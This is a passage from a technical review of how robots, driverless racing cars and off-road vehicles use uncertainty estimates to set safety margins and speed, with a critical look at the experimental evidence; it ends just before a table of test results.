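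Fan and colleagues compared three versions of the policy. With no uncertainty input, the robot moved as if an oncoming obstacle would give way and braked too late to avoid a collision. With double the estimated uncertainty, it kept well clear of the obstacle but never entered a narrow corridor. With the unmodified estimate, it hesitated at the corridor and then went through.

Fan and colleagues also tested 20 simulated robots after narrowing their laser scanners' view from the 180 degrees used in training to between 150 and 60 degrees. At every setting, the uncertainty-aware policy collided less often and reached its goal more often than one without uncertainty, and its advantage in success rate grew as the view narrowed. At 60 degrees, it also got stuck more often. The test had no equally cautious baseline, so general caution could explain part of the advantage.

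Yao and colleagues added a rule that penalises the robot during training for entering a circle around a person's current position or either of the next two predicted positions. A separate network predicts each person's next five positions, and the policy receives these together with their error ranges. The circles around the predicted positions grow with the error range. If the robot has a radius of 0.2 metres, the person has a radius of 0.4 metres and the error range is 0.3 metres, the robot's centre has to stay 0.9 metres from the predicted position. If the error range grows to 0.8 metres, that distance rises to 1.4 metres, and a robot 1.2 metres away starts to receive a penalty even though it hasn't moved.

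The engineer sets a limit on the average cost per run. The training software increases the penalty when the robot exceeds the limit and reduces it when the robot stays below. After training, the policy is fixed, but the error ranges keep adjusting, so the robot's response varies by degree.

### Safety bought with time

In a simulated 12-by-12-metre area with 20 pedestrians who ignored the robot, the full system reached its goal in 96.93 percent of runs and collided in 2.93 percent. The better of two earlier learned systems succeeded in 89.09 percent and collided 3.72 times as often. The paper reports an 8.80 percent higher success rate, which is a relative increase equal to 7.84 percentage points.

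Yao and colleagues also tested two reduced versions, one with neither error ranges nor a cost, and one with the ranges as an input but no cost. They separately varied the cost limit of the full system.

| Version | Collisions | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| No error ranges, no cost | 7.3% | 12.9 s |
| Error ranges as input only | 5.9% | 13.4 s |
| Full system, cost limit 1.2 | 6.2% | 13.0 s |
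| Full system, cost limit 0.8 | 5.4% | 13.6 s |
| Full system, cost limit 0.6 | 3.0% | 16.2 s |
| Full system, cost limit 0.4 | 2.8% | 18.5 s |

At similar travel times, the full system collided about as often as the version that only received the error ranges. It was clearly safer only when it took around three seconds longer. In familiar crowds, much of the improvement therefore seems to come from longer trips, although the results for each cost limit come from a single training run. The comparison lacks a system trained with the same kind of cost but with circles of a fixed size, which would show whether the changing error ranges prevent collisions better than a constant margin does.

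Training the robot among pedestrians who ignored it prevented far more collisions than the error ranges did. When Yao and colleagues trained the full system among people who made room for the robot, it collided in 49.52 percent of runs among people who didn't. When they trained it among people who ignored the robot, it collided in 2.93 percent of runs among people who didn't make room and 0.08 percent of runs among people who did. A robot trained this way assumes that nobody will give way, which is a form of constant caution.

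### Crowds unlike the one in training

Yao and colleagues changed the crowd in three ways. In one test, a fifth of the pedestrians could walk at up to 2 m/s, twice the usual maximum. In another, all the pedestrians followed a different model of how people avoid each other. In the third, they walked in tight groups. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Crowd | No error ranges, no cost | Error ranges as input only | Full system |
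|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Some people rushing | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Different avoidance model | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% |

The second change made the task easier for every learned system, so the rushing people and the groups are the more informative tests. The full system had by far the fewest collisions in both, but took over four seconds longer on average than either reduced version. Yao and colleagues didn't vary the cost limit in these crowds, so we can't tell whether the full system had fewer collisions because it was cautious in the right situations or because it was more cautious overall. The prediction network contributed little, since a version that assumed everyone would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction did about as well.

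Yao and colleagues then ran the policy, without further training, on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace. The robot slowed down for a person about to cross its path and passed behind them, and it reached its goal through dense groups of people. The researchers didn't run another policy for comparison. In one demonstration, a person walked in circles around the robot, and the error ranges grew because the predictor handled this motion badly. After the person stopped, the ranges shrank to almost nothing in about three seconds. If the person had then suddenly started walking again, the first prediction would have had almost no allowance for error.

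### Ellipses in place of circles

Prediction errors are often larger in one direction than in another. A circle wide enough for the larger errors also blocks space on either side that the person is unlikely to enter. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of past errors. In training, they also based the weight of the penalty on the worst 5 percent of recent runs instead of the average run.

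They compared their system with the 2025 one in three new kinds of crowd. In the first, people crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 m/s. In the second, people merged into a narrow stream. In the third, most people sped up partway through.

| Crowd | Collisions, 2025 system | Collisions, ellipses | Time, 2025 system | Time, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.7% | 2.2% | 17.5 s | 17.0 s |
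| Crossing | 26.8% | 21.4% | 18.8 s | 17.4 s |
| Merging | 19.9% | 13.3% | 31.7 s | 27.2 s |
| Speeding up | 30.1% | 24.3% | 17.8 s | 17.0 s |

The new system had fewer collisions and was also faster, so slower driving can't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues also combined the new training with the old circles, which shows how much the shape mattered. The ellipses accounted for about four of the five percentage points gained in the crossing crowd, but less than one of the six among people who sped up. In the crossing and merging crowds, the ellipses covered 60 percent less area than the circles on average and still contained the person's true position more often. This is good evidence that a well-placed margin can prevent more collisions than a larger one. The new system was somewhat less comfortable for people, though, because the robot spent more of its time in their future paths.

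The averages from the same tests hide large differences between steps. In the crossing crowd, the circles were meant to contain people's next positions 90 percent of the time, but did so 88 percent of the time at step 10, 52 percent at step 40 and 91 percent at step 80. The ellipses fell to 74 percent at step 40. Both systems cap the size of their ranges, which removes the formal guarantee. A sudden change in the crowd can also make errors grow faster than the ranges.

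### Checking a move before making it

A planner that treats wide error ranges as forbidden areas can be left with no allowed moves. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) lets plans enter these ranges with a penalty, then checks the plan before the robot carries it out. If the plan comes too close to someone's range, the robot looks for a safe alternative among holding its course, slowing down and braking, either straight or in a turn. If none passes the check, it brakes anyway.

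Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the robot comes too close to someone. The bound is the sum of the target rate, a term that shrinks slowly over time, and the share of steps on which the robot failed to track someone or had no move that passed the check. The proof doesn't assume that a safe move always exists, but each step without one weakens the guarantee, so it may be quite weak in a very dense crowd.

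In one simulated crowd of eight people, an older planner, which had to stay completely outside its error ranges, reached the goal in 20 percent of runs. With a steadier way of adjusting the ranges and the new check, the robot reached the goal every time and in half the time. But it came too close to someone in two of its ten runs, while the older planner did so in one. Without the check, the robot was about two seconds faster but passed 4 centimetres closer to people on average. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot.

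### Errors that make the robot's task easier

All these systems become more careful after a bad prediction, but a person who steps aside for the robot also causes a bad prediction, even though the robot now has more space. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether each person is reacting to the robot. It starts with the 2025 system, trained among people who ignore the robot, and adds an adjustment learned among people who make room. The robot applies more of the adjustment and takes a more direct route near people who seem to react, and keeps to the cautious policy near others.

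In three crowds that mixed both kinds of people, adapting to them made the robot's paths 16 percent shorter than with the cautious policy alone. But the robot collided in 4.9 percent of runs on average, compared with 1.8 percent for the cautious policy.

Santjoko and colleagues also tested fixed amounts of the adjustment, from none to all of it, which few other researchers have done. Larger amounts generally gave shorter paths but fewer successful runs. Varying the amount from person to person gave a better balance than keeping it fixed, but in this test the robot was told correctly who would react. When the robot estimated this itself in simulation, it was right about 85 percent of the time and had almost as many successful runs. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, the estimates were 73 percent accurate, averaged over people who reacted and people who didn't. In trials on a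 real robot, the researchers supplied the correct answers.

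## A racing car whose throttle follows a classifier's doubt

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a driverless racing car whose speed command drops in steps as a neural network becomes less certain about the track ahead. The car can slow down while keeping its course, whereas most robots that adapt to people change course or leave more room. The researchers, from Oxford Brookes University and TU Delft, used a car that competes in Formula Student AI, a British contest on tracks marked with coloured cones.

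The car's main software finds the cones with a camera and a laser scanner, maps them, and plans a path and a speed. A separate classifier uses the camera image to assign the track ahead to one of seven classes. The track counts as straight if it turns less than 15 degrees from the car's heading. Beyond that, a left or right bend is easy up to 35 degrees, medium up to 60 and hard above 60. The classifier's uncertainty lowers the speed that the planner has requested, but the classifier has no role in steering.

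### Weight on sets of bends

An ordinary classifier gives each class a probability. The racing car's classifier, a random-set neural network, can also put weight on a set of classes without dividing that weight among them. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. When a covered face comes up, an observer can only record "1 or 2". The network can likewise put weight on "medium left or hard left".

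Suppose it puts 0.5 on medium left, 0.1 on straight, and 0.4 on the set of medium and hard left. The software splits the weight of each set equally among its members, which gives medium left a probability of 0.7, hard left 0.2 and straight 0.1. It then calculates the entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p·log₂ p,

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all seven are equally likely. In this example, it is 1.16 bits.

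Splitting each set's weight evenly among its classes loses information. If all the weight is on the set containing medium left and hard left, the prediction doesn't specify how likely each one is. If half the weight is on each class separately, the prediction is that they are equally likely. The entropy after splitting is 1 bit in both cases, so the car responds in the same way. The 2023 paper also proposes measuring epistemic uncertainty by the range of probabilities a class could have, but the car's speed rule doesn't use this measure. For medium left, the range would be 0 to 1 in the first case and exactly 0.5 in the second.

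### Tests on still images

Manchingal and colleagues used 735 images for training and validation and 184 for testing. They compared the random-set network with an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian neural network, which estimates a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. They also tested a simpler task with three classes: straight, left and right.

| Network | Accuracy, seven classes | Accuracy, three classes |
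|---|---|---|
| Random-set | 75.5% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Bayesian | 56.5% | 82.6% |

With seven classes, the random-set network classified 139 images correctly and the ordinary network 125. This 14-image lead is encouraging but could shrink on another track. With three classes, the random-set network still misclassified 23 images, so not all its errors came from confusing similar bends.

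The researchers didn't test an ensemble, the method that came closest to the random-set network on several benchmarks in the 2023 paper. A random-set network has a practical advantage for a racing car because it needs only one pass per image and runs as fast as an ordinary network.

Another 268 images, not used in training, showed randomly placed cones, fallen cones or confusing turns. The random-set network's entropy was generally higher on these than on the ordinary test images, and the difference was clearer than for the other two networks. Manchingal and colleagues chart the distributions but don't report how many images of each kind would have made the car slow down.

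### Five speeds

The entropy of seven classes can't exceed log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. Manchingal and colleagues give entropies in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, in one place, but the thresholds must be in bits. If they were in nats, the car would never slow down, because the entropy can't exceed 1.95 nats. The last column of the table shows the probability of the most likely class if the other six shared the rest equally.

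| Entropy | Speed command | Share of maximum entropy | Probability of the likeliest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% | Below 78% | Above 53% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% | 78–82% | 50–53% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% | 82–85% | 46–50% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% | 85–93% | 36–46% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% | Above 93% | Below 36% |

These thresholds are high. If four of the seven classes each had a probability of 25 percent, the entropy would be 2 bits and the car would continue at full speed. It would also do so if hard left and hard right each had a probability of 50 percent, which gives 1 bit. Manchingal and colleagues suggest slowing slightly when the classifier is uncertain between two similar classes, but uncertainty between only two classes cannot reach the first threshold.

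Entropy also doesn't measure how much the possible bends differ. On the test images, entropy averaged 2.31 when the classifier confused a hard right with an easy left, and 2.45 when it confused a hard right with a medium right. At those values, the rule would cut the speed to 80 percent for the first error and 60 percent for the second, although mistaking right for left is more serious.

### Two test drives

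Manchingal and colleagues ran the system on the car and plotted the planner's speed command alongside the reduced command. On a normal track, the two commands were close for the first 35 seconds, on straights and gentle curves. Over the next 15 seconds, a few brief spikes in entropy caused small dips in the reduced command. Between 50 and 80 seconds, in tighter or less clear sections, clusters of spikes lowered it more sharply, at times almost to zero. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the entropy often exceeded 2.6. The reduced command stayed well below the planner's there and frequently dropped close to zero.

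The system therefore works in real time on a real vehicle, and it commands a lower speed on a confusing track. But the researchers don't report how many cones the car hit or how often it left the track, with or without the rule. They also give no lap times, and they didn't test a car that was equally cautious everywhere. We can't tell from the plots whether slowing down prevented any failures.

The near-stops on the normal track may have been false alarms. The planner uses a map of the cones built from laser scanner and camera data, and this map can be accurate even when the classifier is unsure whether a bend is easy or medium. The map can also be wrong when the classifier is confident, because the classifier's entropy doesn't measure errors in the map.

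Part of the entropy may reflect that a bend is coming. Straights were the most common class in the data, and correctly classified straights had an average entropy of only 0.61. A rule that slowed the car for every bend, without estimating uncertainty, might have produced a similar plot on the normal track.

In a fair test, the researchers would slow a second car evenly until its lap times matched the first car's, run both cars many times around the track with fallen cones, and count the cones each one hit.

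*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses random-set networks to classify weather and cones for autonomous racing, but not to control speed. Manchingal and colleagues plan to extend their own system to object detectors that combine cameras, laser scanners and radar.

### Confident errors and sudden stops

The speed rule uses the classifier's entropy but not the class it predicts. If the classifier is confident and wrong, the car drives at the planner's speed, as it would without the classifier. This does no harm if the planner has mapped the cones correctly, but if the same misleading view affects both systems, the car enters the bend too fast. Some of the misclassified test images had an entropy below 2, so the rule would not have slowed the car for them. In tests of a different driving system, *Centaur* (2025) found that the best uncertainty measure flagged only 62.8 percent of the scenes in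 which the planner failed.

Manchingal and colleagues suggest also using the predicted class to set the speed. Confident errors would then matter more, because a car that confidently classified a hard bend as straight would apply full throttle.

The last step of the rule creates a different problem, because the car's speed drops from 60 percent of the requested value to zero when the entropy rises from 2.59 to 2.60. If the other six classes share the remaining probability equally, a drop of about one percentage point in the most likely class would raise the entropy from 2.59 to 2.61. For a planned speed of 10 m/s, the command would fall from 6 m/s to zero between one image and the next, and could jump back just as quickly. Cutting the power abruptly in a fast bend can also destabilize a car.

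If the car does stop completely, the camera image may barely change, so the entropy may stay above 2.6 and the car may not start again. A rule that slowed the car smoothly to a crawl would avoid the jump and let the car move forward until the view became clearer.

Tang and colleagues found that brief spikes in uncertainty need not mean danger for robot arms, and *AdaNav* (2025) reports the same for robots that follow directions in everyday language. Averaging the entropy over several images would prevent some unnecessary stops, but it would also delay necessary ones, and a car moving at 10 m/s travels 5 metres in half a second.

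An uncertain classification is not necessarily a dangerous one. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports tests in which an object detector was most confident about people, who were 0.91 metres away on average, and least confident about cabinets, which were 1.00 metre away on average. A safety margin that shrank as confidence rose would have given people the least room. Higher confidence tended to go with higher estimated risk, but confidence explained only 9.1 percent of the variation in that risk, while the geometry of the obstacles explained 36.8 percent.

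A controller can instead express the uncertainty as a possible error in the road's position. The controller in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) considers several road shapes that fit the camera's estimate to within a set number of centimetres. It then steers closer to the estimated centreline, where an error is less likely to take the car off the road. But when the allowed error reached 20 centimetres, or 80 percent of half the track's width, the possible roads covered nearly the whole track and gave the controller little guidance.

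### Speed rules tested against collisions

In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Wintel, Høeg and colleagues tested a simulated car that produces 128 possible plans for the next two seconds from each camera and laser reading. If the variance of the planned speeds exceeds a threshold, the car brakes towards a stop, so its caution switches on at the threshold rather than increasing with the variance. In towns that were not in the training data, this rule reduced collisions with other vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre.

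Wintel and colleagues also tested the car with its speed reduced by a constant 0.5 or 1.0 km/h. The larger reduction improved the overall driving score about as much as the uncertainty rule did, but the car ran out of time on more routes. They conclude that the rule tends to brake in the right places.

The evidence for this is weak. The driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1, but the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 5 points. On a second benchmark with heavier traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre at a threshold of 0.4, but not at 0.3, which makes the car brake more readily. The driving score fell at both thresholds. The car completed less of its routes at 0.4, and its penalties for collisions and other infractions were slightly higher at 0.3. Wintel and colleagues report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001 percent of about 700,000 frames on this benchmark,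 which is fewer than seven frames. Unless that percentage is a misprint, the rule acted too rarely to explain much of the difference.

Stopping too readily can keep a car from making much progress. In the *Centaur* tests, switching to a fallback when uncertainty was high cut the car's progress score from 86.5 to below 15.

A car can also respond to uncertainty as intended without clearly failing less often. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers to follow other cars along a straight 150-metre road. The cars ahead braked periodically, and the researchers sometimes removed nearby cars from the driver's view. One driver received exact information about which cars were missing, while another received none.

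The uninformed driver learned to drive more slowly and keep more distance in general, so it served as a baseline whose caution came from training. The informed driver braked less and followed more closely on average. When a car ahead was missing from its view, it fell back after a delay. But it completed only a third of the test runs in which the faults varied, and on average it travelled slightly less far than the uninformed driver, so perfect information about the faults did not clearly improve safety.

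Researchers at the University of Tartu and their co-authors achieved a larger reduction in collisions by training the uncertainty estimate for use in planning. In *MonoMPC* (2025), a robot with a single ordinary camera predicts a range of possible clearances for each planned path. During training, the software converts this range into a risk estimate and corrects the network when the estimate does not match whether the path was safe. The robot then leaves more room where its predictions are uncertain and moves faster where they are more certain. Research in Estonia's *A robot that knows what it doesn’t know* (2026) reports that, in tests with a wheeled robot and a drone in cluttered rooms, the method led to about a quarter as many collisions as a version trained without this correction.

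This is good evidence for calibrating uncertainty against real outcomes. The racing team could do something similar by recording how often the planned path hits a cone at each level of entropy and setting the speed steps to match. The Tartu comparison doesn't show whether a constant margin would have worked as well, because both versions estimated uncertainty. *DUGM-R* tested fixed margins around moving obstacles in simulation, and margins that varied with uncertainty performed better.

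## An off-road vehicle that slows only where its uncertainty could hurt it

The racing car slows down for a confusing image even when there is nothing nearby to hit. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describe a planner in which uncertainty matters only if it could bring the vehicle into a hazard. They tested it on a Polaris RZR, a full-sized off-road vehicle, which drove through fields, woods and trails with no map, only a list of GPS waypoints.

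### How an ellipse sets the speed

A model predicts the vehicle's motion over the next five seconds, in steps of 0.02 seconds. It combines equations for the tyres, engine, brakes and steering with small neural networks that correct the equations' errors. At each step, it also estimates the uncertainty in the vehicle's two position coordinates, heading and forward speed. A covariance matrix P holds the variance of each quantity and records which errors tend to occur together. Seen from above, the uncertainty in position forms an ellipse around the predicted point.

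The model carries the uncertainty forward with the formula

P(t+1) = A·P(t)·Aᵀ + Q·Δt.

The matrix A describes how an error in one quantity leads to errors in the others a step later, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Q is the new uncertainty that arises during the step, which a network predicts from the vehicle's motion, the driving commands and the slope of the ground. Δt is the length of the step.

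Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 m/s for a single long step of one second. Its sideways position starts with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and its heading has an unrelated standard deviation of 0.03 radians, or about 1.7 degrees. A heading error of that size moves the vehicle sideways by 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 metres. If the new uncertainty adds 0.03 to the sideways variance, the total becomes 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.13, a standard deviation of 0.36 metres. At 3 m/s, the heading error would add only 0.008 to the variance instead of 0.09.

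Training fits the ellipse to the errors in recorded drives. For a single quantity with variance P, the penalty for an error e is proportional to e²/P + ln P. If errors are typically half a metre, the penalty is lowest when the predicted standard deviation is also half a metre, and overstating or understating the uncertainty raises it.

The planner is a form of model predictive control. It tries about 18,000 random sequences of steering, throttle and brake commands, predicts a path and a series of ellipses for each, and averages the sequences, giving the most weight to those with the lowest penalties. It scores each ellipse by checking nine points, which are the centre and one point on either side of it for each of the four uncertain quantities, normally two standard deviations away. The point with the highest penalty determines most of the penalty for that step.

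Suppose the vehicle has half a metre to spare on each side of a gap between two trees. The standard deviations in this table are illustrative.

| Speed | Sideways standard deviation | Distance of the outer points | In the gap | In an open field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | Clear | Clear |
| 6 m/s | 0.24 m | 0.48 m | Just clear | Clear |
| 9 m/s | 0.35 m | 0.70 m | Hits a tree | Clear |

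The vehicle slows to 6 m/s for the gap because faster plans have a sample point inside a tree. In the open field, the same uncertainty puts no sample point inside an obstacle, so the vehicle can drive at 9 m/s. The planner also checks the points for rollover, so uncertainty about speed matters in a sharp turn on a slope but not on a flat straight.

The trained model predicts how far the vehicle would drift if nothing corrected its errors for five seconds. The real vehicle replans continually, so the resulting ellipse would be far too large and would keep the vehicle out of tight spaces. Gibson and colleagues add a correction to A that shrinks the ellipse, and they set its strength by hand. They call this a heuristic, because learning the right size would require recordings of the vehicle following fixed paths, which they did not collect. The planner's ellipse is therefore only partly calibrated,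 because training fits it to real errors but one hand-set number then shrinks it and another doubles it.

### Averages, quantiles and the worst case

A planner with several possible costs for the same plan has to combine them into one number. Suppose ten equally likely outcomes have costs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 9.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 1.7 |
| 80 percent quantile | 2 |
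| Average of the worst 20 percent | 7 |
| Worst outcome | 9 |

The quantile, also called value at risk, is the cost that 80 percent of outcomes don't exceed. It doesn't depend on how bad the remaining outcomes are, so it would still be 2 if the worst cost were 90. The average of the worst 20 percent, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), would rise from 7 to 47.5. An engineer can set the level of caution by choosing what share of outcomes, starting from the worst, to average. Averaging all of them gives the ordinary mean. Gibson and colleagues chose the narrowest share, which includes only the worst outcome.

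An error can exceed two standard deviations, so the real outcome can be worse than the worst of the nine points. But the planner picks the worst point separately at each step, which adds some caution. It may treat the vehicle as too far left at one moment and too far right the next, although a real vehicle couldn't do both.

*DR2-MPPI* (2026) adds a penalty to a plan only when its CVaR exceeds a set threshold. Gibson and colleagues avoided such a threshold because it can be difficult to tune.

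### Sliding across an open field

Gibson and colleagues argue that "a problematic amount of uncertainty is impossible to define without context". Uncertainty is always large at high speed, so a penalty on variance that slows the vehicle among trees will also slow it where there is nothing to hit. They found such penalties hard to tune across varied terrain. Lekeufack and colleagues made a similar point about wrong predictions of people far from the robot's path.

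The project's earlier software limited speed with rules based on how close and how dense the hazards were. These rules were hard to tune and worked poorly in new places. They also took little account of direction, so a tree beside the vehicle could slow it as much as a tree ahead. The ellipse can account for direction because it can be long one way and narrow another.

In one drive, the vehicle left a grove of trees and then slid sideways three times on open, muddy ground, at up to about 5 m/s. The model doesn't use the appearance of the ground, so it had not predicted the slides. The planner kept the throttle high but required a wide margin in the direction of the slide, and the vehicle hit nothing. A rule that scaled speed by uncertainty alone would probably have slowed the vehicle down. But this was only one drive, and the ground was not free of hazards, since the second slide began when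 the vehicle turned to avoid a tree and a bush.

Direct penalties can work when the hazard itself causes the uncertainty. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) simulated a Land Rover on a course whose large bumps make its motion hard to predict. They compared four versions of the planner.

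| Penalty on uncertainty | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|
| None | Drove over high bumps and eventually overturned |
| Proportional to uncertainty | Avoided some high bumps but not the largest |
| Proportional, plus a heavy penalty above 0.15 | Slowed before the largest bump and went around it |
| Heavy penalty above 0.02 only | Took the safest path |

The penalties helped on this course, but the vehicle's behaviour depended on thresholds that the researchers had chosen by hand. The same thresholds could make a vehicle avoid open mud where sliding would do no harm.

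### Woods, a ditch and two trail runs

On its longest drive, the Polaris covered about 3.3 kilometres in 8.7 minutes, at an average of 6.2 m/s. It drove fast across open fields, slowed among trees and ditches, and reached the 13.4 m/s safety limit on a trail. At a creek it stopped and reversed, because reflections from the water appeared as a deep ditch in the laser scanner's data. The researchers ended the run there because of a safety problem with the vehicle following the Polaris.

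On another drive, the vehicle had to climb between a tree and a ditch 1.2 metres deep, with little clearance on either side. It slowed down, steered its front wheels precisely to avoid tipping over, and got through. In earlier tests at the same place, the software with speed rules had rolled the vehicle into the ditch. Gibson and colleagues don't report how many times either system attempted the gap.

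They also drove a trail course twice, changing only the distance of the outer sample points from the centre.

| | Two standard deviations | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First section, 1.9 km: time | 204 s | 179 s |
| First section: average speed | 9.5 m/s | 10.75 m/s |
| First section: time at the safety limit | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Second section, 1 km: time | 99 s | 93 s |
| Second section: average speed | 10.3 m/s | 11 m/s |
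| Second section: time at the safety limit | 1% | 6.6% |

Doubling the margin lowered the average speed by 12 percent on the first section and 6 percent on the second. An engineer can therefore make the vehicle more or less cautious by changing a single number. But Gibson and colleagues report no crashes with either setting, so these runs don't show that the extra caution prevented any failures.

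### What else slowed the vehicle

Gibson and colleagues describe a planner that slows the vehicle for several reasons, though they attribute the changes in speed on the long drive entirely to the learned uncertainty. The planner limits the forces on the suspension, which makes the vehicle slow down for ditches, and it penalizes hitting an obstacle at high speed more than hitting it slowly. It also keeps some fixed speed limits for slopes. As the vehicle's sideways tilt increases from 9 to 17 degrees, the limit falls from 6 to 2 m/s.

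The tilt reached about 14 degrees on the long drive, where the limit would be about 3.3 m/s. In the gap beside the ditch it reached 20 degrees, which is more than enough tilt for the limit to fall to 2 m/s. A fixed rule would therefore have kept the vehicle slow at the narrowest part of the gap even if the ellipse had been tiny. The ellipse may still have helped the vehicle position its wheels and slow down beforehand.

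To isolate the effect of changing the ellipse's size, the researchers could compare the original planner with a constant-caution baseline, which would be the same planner with the ellipse fixed at its average size. A gap wide enough at 3 m/s would then also be wide enough at 9 m/s, so only the planner's other rules could make the vehicle slow down for it. If the baseline crashed more often than the original at the same average speed, the difference would be due to the changing ellipse.

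Such a test would be difficult outdoors because the vehicle flattens bushes and grass as it drives, so later runs tend to follow its tracks and go faster. Gibson and colleagues therefore present long drives and individual cases instead of repeated trials, and they chose examples from places where the vehicle's perception was working well. They give no failure rates.

The ellipse also leaves out much of the epistemic uncertainty. Gibson and colleagues describe their estimate as mainly aleatoric and suggest an ensemble of such models to cover the rest. The networks trained on several environments together, so they probably learned an average level of uncertainty. The ellipse is therefore likely to be too small on ground more slippery than average, such as the mud.

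### Ground that the laser has not seen

The ellipse covers errors in the vehicle's motion but not in its map. The planner treats any space with too few laser points as deadly, unless the cameras identify it as trail. It does so because a ditch or cliff edge may appear only as missing data, and hitting ditches too fast caused most of the serious damage to the vehicle during the project. But this rule also slows the vehicle behind tall grass and limits its speed on trails, since a plan that holds 10 m/s for five seconds needs 50 metres of known, safe ground. The rule resembles the strict one that slowed MIT's model car before blind corners.

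A planner can instead assign unseen ground a degree of uncertainty. *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the laser points and draws many possible ground surfaces from it. Across an unseen ditch, the average of these surfaces may be flat and look safe, even though the individual surfaces have steep slopes and steps. The software calculates a penalty for driving over each surface, then uses the average penalty plus κ times the standard deviation.

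Zuo and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot near a partly unseen cliff, with ten trials for each setting on two routes. The table gives the number of trials in which the robot fell.

| Version | Easier route | Harder route |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the average surface | 8 | 10 |
| Average cost over many surfaces, κ = 0 | 2 | 10 |
| κ = 0.842 | 2 | 8 |
| κ = 1.645 | 1 | 1 |

On mountain terrain that the scanner measured well, the robot succeeded in every trial with all four versions, and changing κ made little difference to how much it tilted. The uncertainty term changed the outcome near the cliff but hardly affected driving elsewhere, which also supports the argument of Gibson and colleagues.

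It is also good evidence that the uncertainty estimate itself prevented the falls. As with the drone planner ORACLE, the version without the uncertainty term (here κ = 0) also serves as the version with a constant penalty. But Zuo and colleagues didn't test a larger weight on the whole terrain cost, and the evidence comes from only two routes.

### Planning for poor traction

Other off-road systems apply CVaR to the terrain instead of the vehicle's position. Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map*, trained a network to predict the range of speeds that a robot might reach on each patch of ground. A robot may drive through a bush or get stuck in it, and an average speed doesn't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose it reaches 2 m/s in nine cases out of ten and stops in the tenth. The average is 1.8 m/s, but the average of the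 worst 10 percent is zero. Weighting the two figures equally gives 0.9 m/s, so the planner would choose a detour on clear ground up to about twice as long.

In a simple simulated grid, the robot's journeys were shorter on average with this mixture than with either figure alone. The robot took risky shortcuts when it used only the average, and avoided almost all vegetation when it used only the worst cases. In a more realistic simulation, accounting for risk improved the success rate by up to 30 percent.

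*EVORA* (2023) compares this kind of caution with a constant penalty on all vegetation. In a simulated area with very dense vegetation, a high constant penalty had the highest success rate because the robot always went around the plants. Planning for poor traction with CVaR could be faster but succeeded less often. When the researchers made the CVaR planners too cautious, the robot got stuck more often and success fell.

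The result was different outdoors, where a four-legged robot had to cross an area mostly covered in grass and bushes. With a high constant penalty, it got stuck and people had to intervene. It did best with a mild form of CVaR that averaged the worst 90 percent of traction values. The constant penalty therefore worked well when the robot could avoid vegetation altogether, but not when it had to pass through some.

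*EVORA* reports a separate simulated test of epistemic uncertainty. Avoiding terrain unlike the training data raised the success rate by up to 30 percent, although the robot took longer to reach its goals.

### A map of speeds

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban et al., 2026) combines a map of costs with a map of speed limits. Its network learned from about four hours of expert off-road driving, without human labels. For each 40-centimetre square around the vehicle, the network predicts a distribution of costs and a distribution of safe speeds. An engineer sets the speed limit by choosing a quantile of the speed distribution. Suppose two squares both have a median of 6 m/s, but the 20 percent quantile is 5.5 m/s on one and 3 m/s on the other. Choosing the 20 percent quantile instead of the median would barely lower the limit on the first square but would halve it on the second.

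The software also uses CVaR for the costs, with a risk setting between 0 and 0.8. At 0, it uses the average cost of each square, and at 0.8, it uses the average of the worst 20 percent of the square's possible costs. The setting rises by 0.02 at each update while the vehicle drives faster than 5 m/s, falls by 0.02 while it drives slower than 2 m/s, and otherwise stays the same. If the updates come with each new map, about five times a second, the setting takes about eight seconds to go from 0 to 0.8 or back.

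This makes the vehicle more careful when it is moving fast and lets it take more risks when it is making little progress. That could get a vehicle moving again after it has stopped in front of harmless grass, but a vehicle that has slowed for a real hazard will also gradually become more likely to drive into it.

Triest and colleagues tested four systems on a full-sized all-terrain vehicle on a snowy course about 1.4 kilometres long. A safety driver intervened if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The intervention counts in the table include collisions.

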